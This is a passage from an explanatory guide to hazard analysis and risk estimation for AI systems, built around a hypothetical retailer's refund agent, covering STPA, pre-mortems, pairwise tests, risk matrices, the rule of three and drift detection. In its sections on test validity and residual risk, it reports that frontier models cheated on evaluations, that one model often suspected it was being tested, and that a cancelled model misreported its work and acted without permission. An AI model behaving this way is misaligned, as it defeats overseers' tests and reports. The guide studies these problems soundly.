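The analyst now works out how each unsafe action could happen. *STPA for Software Systems*, a talk by Google employees (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), lists four places to look for causes: the controller's decision, the feedback, the path the command takes, and the process that should carry it out.

There are several ways the manager could fail to stop the agent from paying claims without evidence. The manager might see the jump in payments and attribute it to a sale. The dashboard might show how many claims the agent has paid but not what evidence it relied on. The manager might try to halt payments, only for the software to reject the command because the manager lacks permission at weekends. Or the command might stop new decisions while payments the agent has already approved still go out. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and training the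 manager would help with only one or two of them.

In some failure scenarios every part works as designed, as when the agent pays a refund before the delivery records are up to date. The courier sends its records once a night. At four in the afternoon a customer whose parcel is a day late asks for a refund, and the agent finds no delivery record. The retailer wants to give customers quick answers, so the agent's instructions are to pay at once for late parcels that have no record. The agent pays, and the parcel arrives at six.

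The retailer has given away the goods even though the customer told the truth, the courier sent its records on schedule, and the agent followed its instructions. If one claim in fifty followed this pattern, the retailer would lose 200 × $40 = $8,000 a day, as much as it loses to all fraud. It would not find these cases among its confirmed frauds, because the customers were honest. The analyst can now write a more specific requirement: the agent must not pay for non-delivery until the courier's records cover the time of the claim. Customers would then wait overnight for an answer, and the retailer would have to decide whether saving $8,000 a day justifies the delay.

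### Workshops and pre-mortems

The people who know how a system really works are often not the people who draw the diagrams. In a scenario workshop, an organisation brings together people with different jobs and gives them a starting situation. For the refund system, a reviewer, a fraud analyst, an engineer, a customer-service worker and a lawyer might be told: "It is the Saturday before Christmas, and the courier's data have stopped." Each person writes down what they would notice and do. The group then follows the situation from cause to harm and records the first visible sign, who would see it and who could act. (A rehearsal differs in that staff practise a response that already exists.)

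The reviewer might mention that on Monday mornings, when the queue is longest, everybody approves low-scoring claims without opening them. Review is then weakest when the retailer may need it most, and a diagram of the refund system would not show this.

A pre-mortem, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is a shorter way to find the weaknesses in a plan. The leader tells the group that it is six months later and the refund system has failed so badly that the retailer has switched it off. Everybody spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the lists are empty, and the discussion begins only after that. People find it easier to explain a failure their manager has just announced than to tell the manager that a project might fail. Writing alone also stops the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else.

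Both methods are quick, but their results depend on who takes part, and people tend to think of recent or vivid failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading AI developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a group has found all the hazards or missed some.

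### Combining conditions to find edge cases

Many edge cases are ordinary conditions in an unusual combination. An analyst can generate them mechanically by listing the conditions that vary from claim to claim and combining their values. But the number of combinations grows as 2 to the power n, where n is the number of parts in the system's state, according to Klein in Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations.

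A common shortcut in software testing is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Take four conditions with three values each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. These nine test claims contain every possible pair:

| Test | Tracking record | Order | Photograph of damage | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Delivered | One parcel | Clear | $199 |
| 2 | Delivered | Two parcels | None | $200 |
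| 3 | Delivered | Gift to another address | Shows a different item | $201 |
| 4 | Not delivered | One parcel | None | $201 |
| 5 | Not delivered | Two parcels | Shows a different item | $199 |
| 6 | Not delivered | Gift to another address | Clear | $200 |
| 7 | Blank | One parcel | Shows a different item | $200 |
| 8 | Blank | Two parcels | Clear | $201 |
| 9 | Blank | Gift to another address | None | $199 |

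The amounts fall on either side of the agent's $200 limit because software often fails at boundaries. The analyst then has to decide the right answer to each claim, which often reveals the problem. In test 6, the courier has no record of a delivery, but the customer has sent a clear photograph of broken goods, which suggests that the parcel arrived. The retailer may never have specified which evidence the agent should rely on.

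The nine tests can miss a failure that depends on three conditions at once, because any three of the conditions have 27 combinations of values and the tests cover only nine of them. For example, they would miss a failure that needs a blank record, two parcels and no photograph. The method also doesn't cover conditions that nobody listed, such as the hour when the courier sends its records.

### What each method finds and misses

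| Method | Starting point | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMEA | Each part | Faults in parts that nobody thinks about | Combinations, and harm without a fault |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Combinations of causes, and safeguards that block many of them | Other unwanted events, and causes that influence each other |
| STPA | Losses and control | Missing feedback, bad timing, harm when every part works as designed | Faults in parts that the diagram leaves out |
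| Workshop or pre-mortem | People's experience | Informal habits and workarounds | Anything outside the group's experience |
| Combining conditions | A list of conditions | Gaps in the rules for unusual cases | Conditions missing from the list, and failures that develop over time |

The divisions are less sharp in practice. A good FMEA analyst may notice that the reviewers' queue will overflow, and an STPA analyst will usually consider broken parts too. The methods differ in which problems an analyst can find just by following the steps.

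### Evidence that the methods work

In a Google pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months to see whether STPA could make a service more reliable. Mylius reports that they found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for two people, but defects are easier to connect with incidents in hindsight, and no second team spent the same five months using another method for comparison.

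Klein and colleagues describe a later case in which the analysis came first. Google Maps was building a system to mark closed roads. The system received files of current closures, compared each new file with the previous one, and added or removed whatever had changed. If an attempt to add a closure for a parade failed, the next file would still contain that closure, so the comparison would show no change. The system would never try again, and drivers would keep arriving at the closed road.

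The engineers found the flaw before they built the system. In the podcast, Klein recalls that a 90-minute session revealed about three gaps in the design. According to the talk, the analysis took 26 engineer-hours, while repairing such a flaw once the system is running would take months of work.

The trouble starts when a request to update the map fails, so Klein and colleagues are a little generous to STPA when they stress that "No component failed". An FMEA row for that request could have led to the same discovery if the analyst had followed the effect as far as the next file. The deeper error was to assume that the previous file matched the map, and an analyst looking for missing feedback is more likely to notice that assumption.

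USENIX's article reports that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. All of this evidence comes from people who promote the method, and they counted the problems they found but not the ones they missed.

Independent comparisons are smaller and less favorable to STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and had them apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced significantly more distinct software safety requirements, but it took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. However, they were beginners, and identifying more requirements does not necessarily make a system safer.

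Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and got results similar to those of their earlier STPA of the same system. The first analysis may have helped them with the second, which would make the methods look more alike than they are. Even so, the study is a reason to doubt that an organisation with a thorough FMEA is missing many hazards.

STPA also takes time and practice. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes a small analysis of a programme that selected training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which came to about 50 hours of work. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop attended, and that most of those who attended such workshops never tried STPA on their own systems.

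### Applications to machine learning

Several groups have adapted STPA to systems that learn from data. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's *From Silos to Systems* (2024) provides guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which extend the method to harms beyond death and damage to property or the environment. In the refund system, one such harm might be that customers who write poor English have valid claims denied more often.

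*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds the development process to the diagram and tries out this version on an automatic emergency-braking system. Without this addition, a diagram of the refund system would leave out whoever decides which past claims count as fraud in the training data. Like the manager with the halt button, that person controls the classifier, but they may get no feedback about the consequences of their decisions.

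*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts about AI for each part of a control loop, to help analysts who know STPA but not AI. It concentrates on a simple loop and does not fully cover systems with several AI agents or with controllers that are part human and part AI. The refund system is close to the second kind, because an agent and reviewers share the decisions.

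Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They worked from public documents about several developers and combined STPA with two other methods. One of these, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. This analysis suggested that safeguards could weaken together as staff made a series of sensible adjustments: exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more work under the same rules.

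This could happen at the retailer. A manager raises the agent's limit from $200 to $300 for the Christmas rush and forgets to lower it. An engineer switches off an alarm after two false warnings. The number of claims grows by a fifth while the number of reviewers stays at fifty. An analyst who studied the original control structure would find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from how far the retailer has since moved away from it.

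These papers show that analysts can apply the methods to AI and get plausible scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their scenarios occur in practice.

### Language models as drafters

STPA involves a lot of routine writing. A diagram with six control actions gives 6 × 4 = 24 possible kinds of unsafe action, and looking for the causes of each in four places gives 96 questions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes using language models to support the work because the method is labour-intensive and needs experts. Mylius says a systematic method breaks the analysis into small, documented tasks, which are easier to give to a language model and to check.

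Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, and a separate model instance to sort them into general types. They warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage, so they treat the results as candidates. They also used a language model to suggest patterns of gradual weakening. They discarded some of their early patterns, including one that was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and another that amounted to ordinary software quality management.

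Using a language model therefore speeds up drafting but not checking. If a model wrote five scenarios for each of the 96 questions, someone who spent five minutes on each scenario would need 40 hours to read them all. The model also has no information about the reviewers approving claims without opening them on Monday mornings unless somebody includes it in the prompt. It makes sense to use the model to produce the obvious scenarios in bulk and spend the workshop on what only the staff know.

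### The objection that nobody can list unknown failures

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the right part, cause, loss or condition. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, published a formal procedure for STPA because analysts had been applying the method ad hoc. A formal procedure can ensure that analysts all consider the same questions, but they still have to think of the answers themselves. They may believe a finished list is complete because they can't see what is missing.

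An organisation can limit an outcome without knowing every cause. Leveson, quoted in USENIX's article, describes the aim as "controls that will enforce the necessary constraints". Suppose the refund agent normally pays about $240,000 a day by itself, and the retailer programs the payment tool to stop at $300,000 until a person restarts it. The limit holds whether the cause is a blank field, a badly worded instruction or something nobody has imagined, and the unexpected loss can't exceed about $60,000 on a normal day. Similarly, isolation would have contained Anthropic's security tests even though nobody had foreseen the misunderstanding about internet access.

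This reply is strong, but the payment cap protects only against the loss the retailer had in mind. It does nothing for customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, and on a busy day it would delay honest customers' money. It also wouldn't stop slow losses. The premature refunds would cost $8,000 a day, far too little to reach the cap, but almost $3 million in a year.

A constraint can also fail in practice. Google's delay before a resource cut was useless because nobody knew that a cut was pending. Some uncertainty therefore remains, but it is easier to manage. The retailer could probably list the losses it cares about on one page, and it can test whether the cap works, although it could never list every cause of a wrong payment.

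Safety researchers disagree about how far to rely on such designs. *Safe by design?* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts Leveson's view that engineers should design controls that make a system safe with the view of many in resilience engineering, who put more weight on people's ability to cope with what designers did not foresee. The refund system needs some of both, because the cap can stop the payments, but a person still has to work out why they rose and decide when it is safe to resume them.

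### When to stop

An analyst could always ask one more "why", so a practical rule is to stop when a deeper answer would not change the safeguard. If the agent sends every claim with a blank tracking field to a reviewer, and the reviewers can handle them all, the analyst doesn't need to know whether the field is blank because of a new format, a broken cable or a strike at the courier. If the retailer wants to prevent the blanks, the analyst has to keep tracing the cause.

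An STPA team can also stop once it has considered all four ways each control action could be unsafe and looked in all four places for causes. If that is too much work, Mylius suggests following only the unsafe actions that could lead to the loss that matters most. In Google's podcast, Jeffrey Snover, an engineer at the company, explains that designers of a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier have to deal with every scenario, but that this doesn't work for commercial software. His colleagues compare scenarios partly by how much they would cost to prevent.

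Sometimes the information needed to complete the analysis is missing. Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from public documents who in a typical AI company has the authority to pause or restrict an agent, so they recorded the gap as a finding and as something for companies to disclose. The retailer's analyst can likewise record that nobody knows whether the payment tool can cancel approved payments. This is a useful result, and an engineer can probably find the answer in an afternoon.

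Two analysts working separately can also estimate how many scenarios they have missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one lists 20 scenarios and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first one's scenarios. If that analyst finds about half of all scenarios, the total is about 15 / 0.5 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because a scenario that is obvious to one analyst tends to be obvious to the other, which makes the overlap too large. A large overlap therefore doesn't reliably show that few scenarios remain, but if the lists hardly overlap, it is much too early to stop.

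A finished analysis goes out of date, just as a test result does. The analyst should revisit the affected control actions and feedback after each change to the refund system, and whenever something goes wrong in a way that is not on the list.

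## How likely and how bad is each failure?

To decide which of the 25 scenarios to deal with first, the retailer has to estimate how often each failure will happen and how much harm it will do. There are several ways to combine the two estimates, and the quickest can rank failures in the wrong order.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. The retailer might use this one:

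| How often it happens | Under $10,000 each time | $10,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10 times a year | Medium | High | High |
| 1 to 10 times a year | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than once a year | Low | Low | Medium |

The agent that refunds late parcels before the courier's records arrive loses $8,000 a day, so this failure goes in the top left cell. A weekend of payments without evidence might happen once in ten years and cost $150,000, so it goes in the bottom right. Both are rated Medium, although the first costs about $2.9 million a year and the second averages $15,000 a year.

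In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calls this problem range compression. Cox argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. The retailer's matrix rates a fault that costs $9,000 and happens nine times a year as Low, but at $81,000 a year that fault costs over five times as much as the rare bad weekend. Such reversals are most likely when frequent failures are mild and rare ones are severe. Cox warns that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

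Cox also worked out what a matrix needs for every risk rated High to be larger than every risk rated Low. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains the result. A High cell can't share an edge with a Low cell, because the largest risks in the Low cell would exceed the smallest in the High one. A High cell also can't be in the row for the rarest events, since that row includes events so rare that they cost almost nothing per year. The retailer's matrix meets both conditions, but it still rates a $150,000 fault that happens twice a year above the premature refunds, which cost almost ten times as much. The second condition also prevents a High rating for the rarest catastrophes, although many people would want one for even a tiny chance of killing somebody.

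Talbot (2018), a risk-management practitioner, defends risk matrices as a way to start a discussion, keep a workshop on track and direct managers to the biggest risks. The discussion may be more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings but objects that examining a matrix without the information people put into it does not reflect how matrices are used in practice.

This is a fair defence of the workshop but a weaker one of the matrix. Cox noted in 2008 that little rigorous research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Talbot argues from experience. The retailer's staff also need rough figures for frequency and cost before they can choose a cell, so they could write those figures down and rank the failures by them.

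### Risk priority numbers

Failure mode and effects analysis often uses a score called the risk priority number. Analysts rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. Suppose the agent might send one customer's bank details to another, with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 5. It might also pay refunds a day late, with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 5. The scores are

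9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and 3 × 6 × 5 = 90.

Few people would consider these two failures equally urgent. The ratings are ordinal, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Changing the severity ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would keep their order, but the leak would then score 256 × 2 × 5 = 2,560 and the late refund 4 × 6 × 5 = 120. The tie would become a 21-fold difference without any new information about either failure.

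Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) adds that the scores can be highly subjective. The detection rating is also a problem because late detection often makes a failure more severe. The premature refunds cost $8,000 if somebody notices them on the first day and $480,000 if it takes 60 days, so an analyst has no single severity value to multiply by.

### Expected loss

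*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with real quantities and probability distributions. The simplest quantity is expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its cost. It ranks the refund system's failures correctly by average cost and shows how much a safeguard is worth. A weekend alarm that prevented the $15,000-a-year failure would not be worth $50,000 a year unless it also caught other failures.

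Expected loss does not show how the loss is spread out. A certain loss of $100,000 and a 1% chance of losing $10 million have the same expected value, but only the second could bankrupt a small retailer. Expected loss also depends on whose losses count. If the agent wrongly refuses a valid $40 claim, the retailer's accounts show a saving of $40. An analyst who wants to count the customer's loss has to add it, along with harms that are hard to price, such as distress. Banks face similar choices when they rate each model's materiality, meaning how much damage its errors could do.

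### What a clean test proves

An organisation can estimate some failure rates by testing. Suppose the retailer runs the agent on 3,000 independent test claims and finds no harmful errors. If p is the true chance of a harmful error on a claim, the chance of n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 claims it gives an upper bound of 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 claims a day, that is 10 harmful errors a day.

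The agent may make far fewer harmful errors than that, or none, but an agent that made 10 a day would still have a 5% chance of passing the whole test. To lower the upper bound to one a day, the retailer would need 30,000 tests without a harmful error. A single harmful error in the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 16 a day.

The bound is weaker for any particular kind of claim. If one claim in a hundred involves an order sent in two parcels, the test contains about 30 of them. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such claims is about 10%. The rule also assumes that the claims in use resemble those in the test, which would no longer hold if an attacker found a claim that the agent misjudges and sent it repeatedly.

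### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 relaxes human oversight as cases accumulate. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face in Nolla Health's app, and an AI system can then prescribe a topical acne treatment, but only from a preapproved set, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation. (The two outlets disagree about how often the later reviews take place.)

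If the physicians find no errors in 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 patients without an error, the bound is about 0.6%, or six wrong prescriptions per thousand.

To reach the pilot's next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement requirement, but that could happen even if the true disagreement rate were about 10%. Some disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, and physicians could also agree with a bad recommendation. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

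The condition about serious adverse events is a weak test in such a small group. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. If it does appear in the third stage, a physician should at least review the case, but a wrong prescription with no obvious side effect has only a 10% chance of being in the monthly sample.

These bounds are easier to accept because the likely harm is small. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, and a patient with the wrong cream can usually stop using it. Utah asks for more evidence from Legion, a company whose pilot renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If there were no errors, 250 cases would give a bound of 1.2% and 1,000 cases would give a bound of 0.3%.

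### When tests differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Recent experiments with language models give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers estimated that if these five models tried each variant in a group four times, they would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time on average.

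If each attempt had failed independently, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers. If the refund agent misreads a photograph of a broken lamp in this way, it will probably misread it again when the customer appeals. A second model that checks the first may well make the same mistake.

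Close variants are still useful in a test. Among the best 12 models, failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. Suppose the retailer's 3,000 test claims consist of 750 groups of four variants with a correlation of 0.20. They are then worth about

3,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.20) = 1,875

independent claims, and the bound rises from 10 errors a day to 16. Running 750 claims four times each without any variants would be worth less, because a model that fails on a question often fails on it every time.

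Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates they report would overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the gap between single-try and consistent accuracy matters most for the part of the refund system that examines photographs.

#### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. One way this happens is what NIST calls solution contamination, where an agent finds information it would not have in a realistic setting. For example, if the retailer forgot to remove the "confirmed fraud" field from its past claims, the agent could score perfectly by reading the answers.

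Such shortcuts are common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five models tried to get around the rules, some by doing things the instructions explicitly prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

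Some models cheat on tests far more often than others. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A retailer can't apply these percentages to refund claims, but it has good reason to read the records of some successful tests as well as the failed ones, since an agent may have passed by cheating. Cheating may also be a failure mode in its own right, because an agent that breaks rules to finish a test might break the retailer's rules to close a claim.

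#### Models that suspect a test

AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often this changed its behaviour. But if suspicion changes a model's behaviour, 3,000 clean tests limit only the error rate of a model that suspects a test. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without making it more relevant to live use. The retailer can reduce this problem by running the agent on yesterday's real claims, with the same instructions and tools, and intercepting the payments before any money moves, though the agent may still behave differently if it can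 detect any difference from live use.

### Estimating rare and severe harm

A failure that might happen once in a decade is too rare to wait for enough cases to calculate a rate. A probabilistic risk model instead divides the path to harm into steps that are easier to estimate, gives each step a range rather than a single number, and combines the ranges.

Here is a model of the weekend when the refund agent pays claims without evidence. The ranges are invented, and each has a 90% chance of containing the true value:

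| Quantity | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekend faults in the courier's data per year | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that the agent misreads the faulty data | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody stops the payments before Monday | 20% | 80% |
| Loss if nobody does | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Multiplying the four low values gives a loss of $500 a year, and multiplying the four high values gives $800,000. But all four quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If the quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on the middle of its range, the median loss is about $20,000 a year and the 90% range is about $3,000 to $134,000. The mean is about $39,000, nearly twice the median, because a few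 very bad combinations pull it up.

The simulated range may be too narrow because the simulation assumes that its inputs are independent. An understaffed engineering team might both neglect the agent's instructions and leave the weekend alarm unrepaired, in which case the bad values would tend to occur together.

A rough model is enough to show which estimate to improve first. The estimated chance that the agent misreads faulty data spans a tenfold range, which an engineer could narrow in an afternoon by testing the agent on a few hundred claims with blank fields. The size of the loss is equally uncertain but much harder to test, because it depends on how quickly customers notice.

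#### Asking experts

Where no test is possible, analysts can ask experts, a method called expert elicitation. In a careful version, they ask each expert privately for a range and the reasons for it, show everyone the anonymous answers, and let them revise. Because people's ranges are often too narrow, analysts may also ask questions with known answers to find out whose 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time.

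The Forecasting Research Institute elicited estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

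The historical record is too short to show whether either figure is right. By the rule of three, even a century without such an epidemic would only give an upper bound of about 3% a year, which is compatible with both. Most of the experts also hadn't expected models to reach that level on the test before 2030, but testing for the study suggested that one already had. Being wrong about the timing doesn't mean they are wrong about the effects, but it is a reason to treat 1.5% as a rough judgement.

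The fivefold increase may be more useful than either percentage. An expert who is too pessimistic about epidemics in general will probably overstate both numbers, so some of that error cancels in the ratio. Decisions about safeguards can often rely on such a comparison when the absolute risk is very uncertain.

### Accepting or refusing the remaining risk

After estimating the residual risk, an organisation has to decide what to do about it. The retailer could accept the risk, add safeguards, buy insurance, or choose not to use the agent for certain claims. It is entitled to risk its own $15,000 a year, but it has less right to accept wrongful refusals on behalf of customers, who bear the loss and may not know that an AI system made the decision.

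In Utah, several parties share the decision. The state waives some of its licensing rules for 12 months but does not endorse the technology, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla Health must monitor the risks and may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm. Patients consent and bear any injury. A law professor told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether federal law requires approval for such a system, and Utah can't waive federal rules.

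The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier pilot that let a system from the company Doctronic renew common prescriptions. In an April 2026 letter, the board demanded an immediate suspension and complained that the state had told it about the agreement too late, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* recounts. The state's AI office reported that the incidents so far posed between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Those ratings came from case reports that Doctronic itself submitted. They cover harm in cases already seen, but a decision to continue also depends on how bad other cases might be.

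A developer can also decide not to accept a residual risk. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

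OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, so it didn't have to estimate the absolute risk. It also did not let greater ability make up for less honesty, as a calculation of average benefit might have done. But a developer that only asks whether a new model is worse than the last one will never question the risk it has already accepted. OpenAI also applied its own standard to its own product, though in this case the decision went against its commercial interest.

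Refusing to accept a risk can also cause harm. If the retailer switched off its agent, fifty reviewers could handle only 4,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, and the queue of waiting customers would grow by 6,000 a day. For three months, the retailer might instead let the agent pay only claims that are under $50 and have a complete tracking record, and name the manager who accepts the remaining risk. At the end of the three months, that manager would have to decide again, using data on the first month's confirmed fraud.

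## How can an organisation tell that its data have changed?

The retailer has to wait 60 days to confirm fraud, but it can compare new claims with older ones immediately. Statisticians call this comparison drift detection. It needs no labels, so an organisation can run it as often as it likes, but a difference in the inputs does not show whether the model's answers have got worse.

### Choosing what to compare

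The retailer first needs reference data that represent normal conditions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses either test data that the model never trained on or data from an earlier period when the model performed acceptably. For the refund system, that period must have ended at least 60 days ago.

The reference period can stay fixed or move forward with the current data. Suppose the share of claims from new accounts rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. Chance alone moves the daily share by about 0.2 points, so a comparison with yesterday would not reveal the trend. After 60 days the share is 3 points higher, which a comparison with a fixed reference would show clearly. But a fixed reference from June will also trigger an alarm every December. The retailer could use both kinds of reference, and compare each December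 with the previous one.

The length of the time window also affects how easily a change can be detected. If the courier's feed goes blank for six hours, the fault affects about a quarter of that day's claims but under 4% of that week's. Hourly windows would reveal it sooner, but each contains only about 400 claims, so hourly figures vary more by chance.

### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. The analyst divides a feature or score into bands and calculates

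PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose the retailer sorts claims by fraud score into three bands:

| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

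The index is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. Yet the number of high-scoring claims has risen by half, from 2,000 to 3,000 a day. If reviewers check all of them, the extra 1,000 take up another quarter of the reviewers' total capacity.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary thresholds to an example in Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Yurdakul (2018) objects in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use them without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

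Both error rates depend on the number of records. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the fact that the index divided by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of new and old records, roughly follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution, if nothing has changed. With 10,000 claims on each side and three bands, chance pushes the index above 0.0012 only 5% of the time, so a value of 0.063 is certainly a real change. If there were only 50 new claims, chance would push the index above 0.1 about 8% of the time.

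An analyst can also find such limits by simulation, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. A computer draws thousands of samples from the old proportions, calculates the index for each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) derives limits mathematically from the sample size for a family of similar measures.

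These limits show whether a change is real, but the retailer still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. For that, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions. The analyst adds up the smaller share in each band. Here the total is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%, so one claim in ten has moved to another band. The overlap also works when a band is empty, whereas the PSI becomes infinite.

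### Concept drift that leaves the index at zero

Now suppose fraudsters learn to write claims that score low, while some honest claims start to score high. The number of claims in each band stays the same:

| Score band | Claims a day | Fraudulent before | Fraudulent after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 5,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 40 | 40 |
| High | 2,000 | 150 | 60 |

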